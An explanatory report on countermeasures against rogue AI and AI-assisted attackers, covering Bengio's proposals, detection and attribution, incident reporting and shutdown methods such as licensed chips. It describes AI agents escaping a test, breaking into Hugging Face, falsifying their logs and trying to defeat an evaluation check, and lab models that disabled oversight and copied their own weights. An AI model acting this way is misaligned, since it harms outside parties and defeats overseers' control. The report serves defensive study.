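# Countermeasures Against Rogue AI and AI-Equipped Attackers: What to Build, What to Share and What to Classify

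## What countermeasure research is and why it was proposed

Countermeasure research is the search for defences that limit harm from dangerous AI systems that already exist, or from attackers who use them. It includes software that withstands automated hacking, checks on orders for dangerous DNA, ways to trace an attack to its source, and methods for shutting down a program that has copied itself onto many computers. Most AI safety research aims to make new AI systems behave as their builders intend, whereas countermeasures are meant for cases where a builder failed to do this or never tried.

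Yoshua Bengio proposed countermeasure research to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. He appeared alongside Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

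### Three recommendations, four conditions for harm

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) recommended regulation, open research on safety and governance, and countermeasures. The regulation would be national and multilateral, and would include independent audits and criminal laws to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. The open research would make AI systems safer and help regulators decide what to require. He also called for immediate investment in countermeasures, through "shared as well as classified" work to protect society from "potential rogue AIs or AI-equipped bad actors with harmful goals". He wanted a network of secure laboratories in several countries to do this work.

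Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, had read the written testimony and already held a similar view. In his opening remarks, published in the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he called for a regulator that would invest in countermeasure research as well as write rules. The threats he gave as examples were an AI system that resists any attempt to turn it off and one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened.

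Where countermeasures fit is easiest to see from the four conditions that, according to Bengio, an AI system needs before it can cause major harm. He calls them choke points, because public policy can squeeze each one:

- Access: who can use powerful AI systems, and under what duties and oversight.
- Misalignment: the gap between what a system pursues and what its operators and society want from it.
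- Raw intellectual power: how well the system understands the world and makes plans, which depends on its algorithms, its computing power and its data.
- Scope of actions: what the system can do, over the internet or through people, set against society's ability to prevent or limit the damage.

Regulation and safety research work mostly on access, misalignment and intellectual power. Countermeasures are needed once those efforts have failed and a capable system is pursuing something harmful, either in the wrong person's hands or under nobody's control. They try to reduce every attacker's scope of action, the remaining factor. In Bengio's example, an AI system in control of powerful weapons can do far more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

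The match isn't perfect, because Bengio classes several measures as regulation even though they would shrink an attacker's scope, such as tying each social media account to a person who has registered with ID. Cutting a runaway system off from the computers it runs on also reduces its intellectual power as much as its scope.

### Rogue AIs and AI-equipped bad actors

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues harmful ends outside human control, whether or not anyone intended it to. An AI-equipped bad actor is a person, group or state that deliberately uses AI to cause harm while keeping control of the AI. For example, a criminal who has an AI system write fraudulent emails is a bad actor, but if he lets the system defraud strangers on its own and can no longer control it, he has created a rogue AI.

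Bengio treated deliberate misuse of AI and loss of control as separate threats before the Senate, but later grouped them under the term "rogue AIs". In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), written for a meeting of a working group of the US National AI Advisory Committee on 3 August 2023, he described rogue AIs that people might create intentionally, as harmful tools, or unintentionally, through loss of control. That September, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he used the term for any powerful and dangerous AI system that attempts to carry out harmful goals, "irrespective of whether the outcomes are intended by humans".

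The wider usage has some merit, because many defences work the same way whoever is behind the attack. A patched server keeps out both a human hacker's AI tools and a self-directed AI system. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order from either kind of attacker, and offline backups and vaccine stockpiles help the victims of both.

Punishment and shutdown work differently against rogue AIs than against people who use AI to attack. U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee records show that Bengio argued at the hearing that penalties for counterfeiting humans should be at least as severe as those for counterfeiting money, since high penalties deter people. They deter nobody if no person is directing the system. Russell proposed a compulsory kill switch for AI systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves. A working switch could end the threat from a rogue AI, but a bad actor who still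 has the model and the motive can restart it, or remove the switch beforehand. Using one name for both threats therefore hides the distinction where defenders most need it, when they are considering punishment or shutdown.

### What "shared" and "classified" mean

"Shared as well as classified" is an odd pairing, and Bengio didn't explain it in his Senate testimony. His longer account of the same recommendation there uses neither "shared" nor "classified."

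In Bengio's more specific August statement, academic laboratories would do open research on safety and governance, while countermeasure research would be classified and "shared only within the network" of participating laboratories. In the September essay, he still wants to keep many defensive methods confidential so that attackers can't design around them, but he thinks it "quite likely" that some of the safety methods should be shared with every country.

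Strictly, only a state can classify information, by restricting it under its secrecy law. Bengio's laboratories would be nonprofit, independent of any government and spread over several countries. Unless the member states extended their secrecy rules to these laboratories, "classified" here would mean little more than "confidential".

Taken together, his three documents suggest three levels of openness:

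- Public research is open to everyone. Bengio puts safety and governance research here, and a defence that every government holds comes close to it in practice.
- Shared research is open only to vetted partners, such as the laboratories in his network. The usual arrangement is managed access, in which applicants go through vetting before they receive sensitive data, tools or methods.
- Classified research is research that a state restricts by law.

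One project can involve open publication, limited sharing and classification. A team might publish the fix for a software flaw and give trusted partners the tool that found it, while a government classifies what its spies know about who has been exploiting the flaw.

### The argument for a Plan B

In the essay, Bengio gives two reasons why regulation needs a backstop, which he calls a Plan B. The first is that regulation will be imperfect. Some jurisdictions will have weak rules or none. Companies and armed forces may skimp on safety because they are competing, terrorists and criminal gangs will ignore the rules, and careless people will break them unknowingly. The rules may also arrive late or be wrong, since nobody yet knows the best way to evaluate these risks. The second reason is that even if regulation makes a rogue AI much less probable, "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe"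 is still unacceptable.

The point about leaks is hard to dispute, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. The point about stakes is weaker as he states it. If every nonzero probability of catastrophe is unacceptable, then unlimited spending is justified on any hazard anyone can describe, and there is no basis for choosing between them. He could still defend the more ordinary claim that a very large loss deserves attention even when it's unlikely.

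Neither reason shows that a countermeasure would work, which the argument also requires. Bengio proposes countering an attacker smarter than humans with a defensive AI that is also smarter than humans. He concedes in the same essay that nobody knows how to build one that is guaranteed not to become a rogue AI itself. That part of Plan B therefore has to wait for progress on Plan A, while patching software and stockpiling vaccines can go ahead without it.

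### Is rogue AI too unlikely to plan for?

In 2023, Bengio and Hinton endorsed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, publicly disagreed. Experts still disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reports that some researchers find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

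Part of the dispute is about what counts as loss of control. Broadly, the term means an event in which an AI system acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend and cannot readily stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems could not cause such a case. Their evidence came from laboratories. In one study, models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In the same study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. The situations were staged, and the models that behaved this way usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

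Developments in 2026 have made loss of control in the broader sense something to plan for now, although none of them involved a system that nobody can ever stop. In February, Bengio said in an interview (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that AI behaviour which undermines control had become a major challenge to safety testing in practice. That same month, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

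The objection does not apply to bad actors. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Many defences work against both threats, so a government that thinks rogue AI is a fantasy would still have reason to fund most of the countermeasures on the list. The likelihood of rogue AI matters only to the case for specialised work, such as finding ways to shut down a system that copies itself.

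### Is the money better spent on prevention?

Expected harm is roughly *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that a dangerous system or attacker gets past prevention and *L* is the loss that follows. Prevention lowers *p* and countermeasures lower *L*. If both are halved, expected harm falls to a quarter. But a countermeasure is worth less as prevention improves. A defence that would save 100 lives in an attack saves 50 in expectation when *p* is 0.5, and one when *p* is 0.01. So the objection would be right if prevention were cheap and nearly complete.

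Bengio has grown more hopeful about prevention. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's new research had shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". Even if he is right, a technical fix protects only against systems whose developers adopt it. The hard case is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers can't recall these models after release, and users can remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate in the Singapore Consensus that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that holds, abilities that companies now keep behind safeguards will be available without them within about a year.

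But the same document's contributors also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that the shortage is partly one of incentives to use what researchers have already found. More funding for research on prevention or defence does little to fix that.

Recorded spending weakly supports putting the next pound into defence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has awarded seed grants totalling up to £4 million for projects that safeguard societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues call this a funding gap. The OpenAI Foundation has also promised $25 billion to a set of causes that includes technical solutions for AI resilience, so how small the defensive total looks depends on how much of that money goes to resilience.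 Nobody has measured what an extra pound would achieve in either defence or generative AI.

### Dual use, the offence–defence balance and resilience

Research on defences can be dual-use, meaning that its results help attackers as well as defenders. The standard example is a program that finds flaws in software, since its user can either fix the flaws or exploit them. Bengio and colleagues note in the Singapore Consensus that new AI models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Whether this improves security depends on whether users get patches before attackers exploit the flaws.

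The offence–defence balance describes whether a given advance helps attackers or defenders more. The answer varies by field. Bengio and colleagues leave the question open for cyberattacks. In biosecurity, they cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may widen it. A funder of countermeasures therefore has to guess in advance which side a result will help more, and that guess also affects whether to publish it.

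Some defences avoid the problem more easily than others. An offline backup gives an attacker very little, and the same is true of much of what is called resilience. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, and the *International AI Safety Report* sorts measures into those four categories. Against an AI-enabled cyberattack, a company can resist by requiring more than a password at login, and absorb the attack by isolating infected machines while backup systems keep critical operations running. It can then recover by restoring its data from offline copies without paying a ransom, and adapt by reporting the incident so that others can learn from it.

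Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Incident response in cybersecurity is relatively mature, whereas tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI threats, and the examples in the review come from threats that didn't involve AI. Resilience in one system can also be useless if another system it depends on fails. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. And since everyone shares the benefits of resilience, each company or agency has reason to spend too little on it.

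### What the Singapore Consensus asks of researchers

The Singapore Consensus lists work to address these gaps. Its 2025 edition had three parts, on assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. For the 2026 edition, after a meeting in Singapore in May, the contributors added a fourth part on societal resilience because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone is insufficient.

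To counter cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues ask for AI tools that favour defenders, faster patching (including in critical infrastructure), and monitoring that can detect groups of AI agents attacking together. For biological threats, they want commercial DNA orders screened globally. Their requests on loss of control lean toward prevention: tests that stay valid when a model can tell it is being tested, clear red lines, and ways to verify the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. They also want shared reporting of serious incidents, which they compare to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling their accident data. This research and information belongs at the "shared" level, and the resilience chapter does not call for classified laboratories.

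More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, but they did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. Nor is the document an independent check on the 2023 proposal, since Bengio sat on its steering committee, as he also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. What the two add to his testimony is detail about which defences exist. Arranged by the stage of an attack at which each one acts, the main defences are these:

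| Stage of the attack | Defences that act there | Useful against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation: the attacker gathers materials, accounts and tools | Screening of DNA orders; identity checks on customers | Both |
| Entry: the attacker tries to get into systems or win people's trust | Patched software; login checks beyond a password; media literacy; labels on AI-generated content | Both |
| Spread: the attack is under way | Monitoring of AI agents; isolation of infected machines; defensive AI | Both |
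| Spread: an AI system is running copies of itself | Shutdown of the system and its copies | Mainly rogue AI |
| Damage: people or services are suffering harm | Backup infrastructure; contact tracing and quarantine | Both |
| Recovery | Offline backups; stocks of vaccines and antibiotics; public corrections of false content | Both |
| Aftermath: finding out who or what did it | Attribution; incident reporting | Both |
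| Aftermath: holding someone responsible | Criminal penalties; legal liability | Mainly bad actors |

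## Detecting, attributing and reporting an AI attack

Defenders can't isolate infected machines or shut down a runaway AI system until someone notices the attack. They then have to work out what is behind it, choose a response and tell everyone else at risk. The people who see the first sign are often not the people who make these decisions, and much of the delay occurs in the handoff between them.

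### Who sees the first signs

Signs of an AI attack can turn up at the developer of the AI system, at the cloud provider that rents out the computers it runs on, at the victim, and on the network in between. People in each place hold a different part of the evidence:

| Place | What people there can see | What they usually can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | The model's written reasoning, its commands and its network requests | What is happening on the victim's computers |
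| Cloud provider | Which customer rents the machines, how heavily they run and where they connect | What the customer's program is for |
| Victim | Stolen passwords in use, strange commands, copied or altered files | Which model is attacking, and whether a person is directing it |
| Network operator | Traffic between machines, such as one computer probing many others | Who or what started the traffic, and why |

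A model's developer is usually best placed to detect an attack, but can no longer monitor the model when someone downloads its open weights and runs it elsewhere. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. They also found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

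### From signs to a warning

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to spot threats such as an impending attack. Analysts list in advance the behaviour they would expect to see beforehand (the indicators), then record each documented case of it (the indications). Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applied the method to AI. They proposed seven indicators:

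- Scheming: pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users or the system's operators, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control.
- Deception: giving people false beliefs, through false statements or by leaving out key information.
- Self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or data beyond set limits.
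- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing an unintended goal that looked right in training but causes harm in new situations.
- Drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over successive rounds of deployment.

The accompanying scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to level 5, where control measures have failed and harm is widespread. At level 1, indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

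This partly provides the shared framework that Somani and colleagues found missing. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based it mainly on four closed-door discussions with experts, plus interviews and two crisis exercises. It is not yet known how often each indicator would raise a false alarm. Most of the seven describe a model's behaviour, which the developer can observe far more easily than a victim or a government.

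### Who knew what in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for clues about how the test worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published the same day, events ran as follows:

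| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents in training runs reach the internet and leave messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI allowed | One internal team sees an agent doing both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server | They take it offline, but the leaders in charge don't grasp that agents are communicating |
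| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI is unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | It does not know who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags odd activity on its own systems | Staff see no link to Hugging Face |
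| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | The companies compare evidence and find the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public knows |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | |

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong in May, in June and again on 5 July, so a shortage of sensors explains only part of the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the failure to signs that the company missed or did not act on. Luck also helped the eventual discovery, because the alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the link.

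Hugging Face's staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible for the breach, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the attack when they combined their evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

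The research organisations METR and Redwood Research then sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. Even small falsifications are a problem for attribution, because investigators normally treat a developer's logs as the best evidence of what an AI system did.

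OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response from the scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew in May and how they found the link on 20 July.

The attack is also hard to place on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But it reached a real company's production systems, where the agents gained unauthorized access and tampered with records, which looks more like level 4. A government that tied its emergency plans to the scale would need a rule for tests that affect outside systems.

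### How long victims wait to hear

Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after the break-in started. Other organisations have waited longer. The Australian government learned on 10 September 2026 that the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed 84 days earlier, on 18 June.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) described two cases at Anthropic. A model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Another model, told to fill in a practice form, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website between May and August. The department processed none of them.

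In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything, so a rule giving companies a few days to report after detection would have saved little time, and better monitoring would have saved more. The two Medicare dates aren't enough to determine whether late detection or late notice caused the delay in that case.

### Why attribution decides the response

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise tested how officials might respond to an attack that they couldn't attribute. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour role-play in which participants act as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack from an unknown source hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later,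 participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One of the 12 people in the third group was an official, while all 11 in the fourth were.

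Participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for that help, so blaming the wrong attacker could rule out the response it needed most.

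The design made this finding likely, because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity and then asked participants what to do. Smith and colleagues suggest a comparison run in which participants could attribute the attack quickly, but RAND has not yet reported one. Still, the responses are incompatible because of the choices themselves, and more participants or a different script wouldn't change that.

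Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. To attribute attacks faster, they wanted a way to analyse AI models at short notice, probably in partnership with AI companies, where most of the experts work.

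The Hugging Face attack raised the same question on a small scale. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew the cause, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The intrusion then looked more like an accident than a crime, although the damage was the same.

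### Why most alarms could be false

Autonomous AI attacks are probably a small share of all intrusions, which makes even an accurate test for them unreliable. In a made-up example, autonomous AI systems carry out 10 of 10,000 serious intrusions a year. A test that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would correctly flag 9 or 10 intrusions and wrongly flag about 200.

- True alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
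- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200
- Chance that an alarm is true: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 200) ≈ 4.5%

So about 21 of every 22 alarms would be false. An automatic response would be worthwhile only if responding to a real attack prevented more than about 21 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm caused. Replacing a possibly stolen password easily passes that test, but disconnecting a power grid or striking back at a foreign state almost certainly fails it.

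A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate, both tests would flag about nine real AI attacks and four other intrusions, so roughly 69% of joint alarms would be true. Evidence from the victim's computers can provide an independent check on evidence from the developer. Two tests that use the same logs aren't independent, because one false record could make both wrong.

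Inside an AI company, every alert concerns an AI agent, so staff only have to decide whether the agent has done something it shouldn't. Pausing a test by mistake wastes some computing time and delays some research. Automatic pauses therefore make sense there long before automatic countermeasures make sense across the internet.

### What OpenAI changed

In its August account, OpenAI said that it now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, use tools in training or tests. The monitors alert researchers and security staff. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

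That rule reverses the decision of 27 June, when staff let a suspicious run continue because nobody thought they needed to stop it. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop or restart a run, and who decides when to notify affected outsiders. It is building tools to halt tests across the company, even when nobody answers an alert, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

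OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise that kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident the monitors' designers had never seen.

### Should companies have to report incidents?

As of early November 2026, incident reporting by AI developers in the United States depended heavily on voluntary cooperation. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for this. That month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and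 testing of advanced agents.

As Hoefer explains, the three agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an attacker's instructions are the main cause, which separates loss of control from misuse. The agencies also created channels for reporting near-misses and want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs.

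What OpenAI's staff saw in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, would probably have met this definition or at least counted as a near-miss. A duty that applied only after serious harm would not have required them to report it. The threshold for reporting may therefore matter as much as whether reporting is compulsory.

A US House bill of 25 June would require frontier AI developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, including one with incident-reporting duties, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

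Anthropic has since circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would have to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of certain severe harms. The 72 hours would start when an evaluator finishes an assessment, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, so they could start long after the incident.

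The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. This could strengthen or weaken reporting, depending on which state duties disappear and what replaces them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

The argument for requiring companies to report incidents is that voluntary reporting leaves victims and regulators dependent on each company's goodwill. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With a common record of such incidents, investigators could see which failures recur.

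The main difficulty is getting candid reports. As Hoefer points out, a frank report of what engineers knew and when can help prevent the next incident, but it can also help people sue or prosecute the company. A duty to report could make companies investigate less or write more cautiously. Legal protection for reports might reduce that problem, but it would make it harder for victims to prove their case. Voluntary arrangements have a similar weakness. METR acknowledged that while drafting and editing its report, its staff kept in mind that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, though METR stood by its conclusions.

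### What to publish and what to keep secret

Incident formats and reporting duties work better when they are public. Companies can compare incidents only if they describe them in the same terms, victims need to know whom to contact, and an attacker gains little from knowing what an incident form looks like. Announcing the July attack publicly also helped. Hugging Face did so before it had identified the culprit, so when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials four days later, they already knew of an attack that might explain them.

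Alarm thresholds and sensor locations are better kept secret, because an attacker who knows them can try to avoid detection. Some of the AI agents in the July attack had read the public paper on ExploitGym and put a great deal of effort into defeating a check it described. That effort was wasted because OpenAI had never implemented the check, but a description of a check that was in use could have helped them.

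Some evidence is best shared privately. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to exchange account details and server names to find the link, but publishing live credentials would have invited more break-ins. Detection rates, false-alarm rates and the thresholds behind them should also be shared privately, with vetted evaluators. If no outsider can check these figures, a government that receives an alarm can't tell whether the alarm has a 4.5% or a 69% chance of being true.

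## Shutting down an AI system that has spread

An AI system is easy to switch off when it runs on one machine that someone can unplug, but this gets harder as the system spreads. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could avoid shutdown by quickly copying itself to every server it can access.

An AI system that has spread needs chips, electricity, access to other people's accounts, and network links between its copies to keep running. Each shutdown measure removes at least one of these. Defenders would normally start with the narrowest measure because it harms the fewest bystanders and is the easiest to undo, but narrow measures reach only the copies that someone has found.

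| Measure | What the AI system loses | Who can order it | How fast | Cost to everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revoking credentials | Access to particular accounts, data and tools | Whoever issued the credentials | Minutes | People and programs that share the credentials lose access |
| Suspending cloud accounts | Rented computers | The cloud provider | Minutes to hours | The account's real owner loses service |
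| Cutting power to a data centre | All computing at that site | The operator, or a government where the law allows | Minutes to hours | Every customer at the site goes offline |
| Refusing to renew chip licences | Every chip that needs the licence | Whoever holds the licensing keys | Days | Lawful work on the same chips stops |
| Regional disconnection | Links to copies elsewhere | A government, through network operators | Hours to days | Payments, trade and public services suffer |
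| Global internet shutdown | Links between most copies | Nobody has the authority alone | Unknown | The same, worldwide |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Unshielded electronics, and perhaps mains power | The leader of a nuclear-armed state | Unknown for wide coverage | Possible collapse of power grids, and nuclear war |

The times are rough estimates. They assume that defenders already know what to switch off, and working that out took OpenAI nine days in the Hugging Face attack.

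### Credentials, accounts and power

A credential, such as a password or an access key, proves to a computer that a user or program may enter. Once the issuer revokes it, an AI system can no longer use it to get in. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, has a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or everything running under a company's account. It then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but the product can't block credentials it has no record of.

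Defenders also have to revoke every stolen credential. An AI system that has stolen 50 keys still has 49 after they revoke the first, and may be able to steal more.

Suspending a cloud account cuts off the computers it uses as well as access to it. A provider can usually do this under its contract with the customer, without waiting for a court. But if an AI system has taken over an innocent customer's account, such as a hospital's, suspension also stops the customer's own programs. It doesn't affect copies of the AI system that run with other providers.

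Cutting the power stops every program in a building, including any that has taken over the software staff would normally use to shut the machines down. Data centres have batteries and generators, so someone has to turn off the backup supply as well as disconnect the site from the grid. Anything saved on the disks survives, so a copy of the AI system may start again when the power returns.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) expects the scale of the shutdown needed to jump sharply beyond roughly one data centre. If shutting down one site fails, the system has probably spread so widely that shutting down two or three would fail too. He therefore calls for regulators who can order emergency shutdowns across a whole country, and for prior agreement on who may authorise the harsher measures.

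### Chips that need a licence to run

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed putting a security module in each data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had a valid operating licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and that its firmware (built-in software) was genuine and up to date. If either check failed, the chip would not run.

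CNAS was thinking mainly of export controls, since a licence would let the United States disable chips that a buyer had obtained illegally. The same mechanism could cut off a rogue AI's computing power without anyone having to find the building it was running in.

The licence has to lapse by default. As Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. His own design puts thousands of small security circuits in each chip, and every circuit works in the same way:

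1. It generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs that number with a secret key, which turns it into a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance. An old licence won't work, because the random number is new each time.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls.

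An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without breaking the chip. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 chip.

Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop lawful work. This would also let a rogue AI keep running on chips whose licences hadn't yet expired. Suppose each licence lasts four days and renewals are spread evenly over that time. If the authority stopped issuing licences, half the chips would still be running two days later.

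Cutting the power would be faster. In Petrie's design, the allowance starts at zero whenever a chip is switched on, so after even a brief cut the chips would stay idle until the authority issued new licences. An accidental power cut would also idle a hospital's chips, and the hospital would need a working connection to the authority to restart them.

The licensing keys also become a target. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys.

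### What has been built since 2024

Much of what CNAS wanted was already in use for other purposes in 2024. The iPhone's security hardware, for example, prevents the installation of unauthorised apps. Wired (2024) reported that Nvidia's AI training chips came with secure cryptographic modules. It also described a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. However, this method locks a model, and a rogue AI could run on a chip whose owner had never installed the lock.

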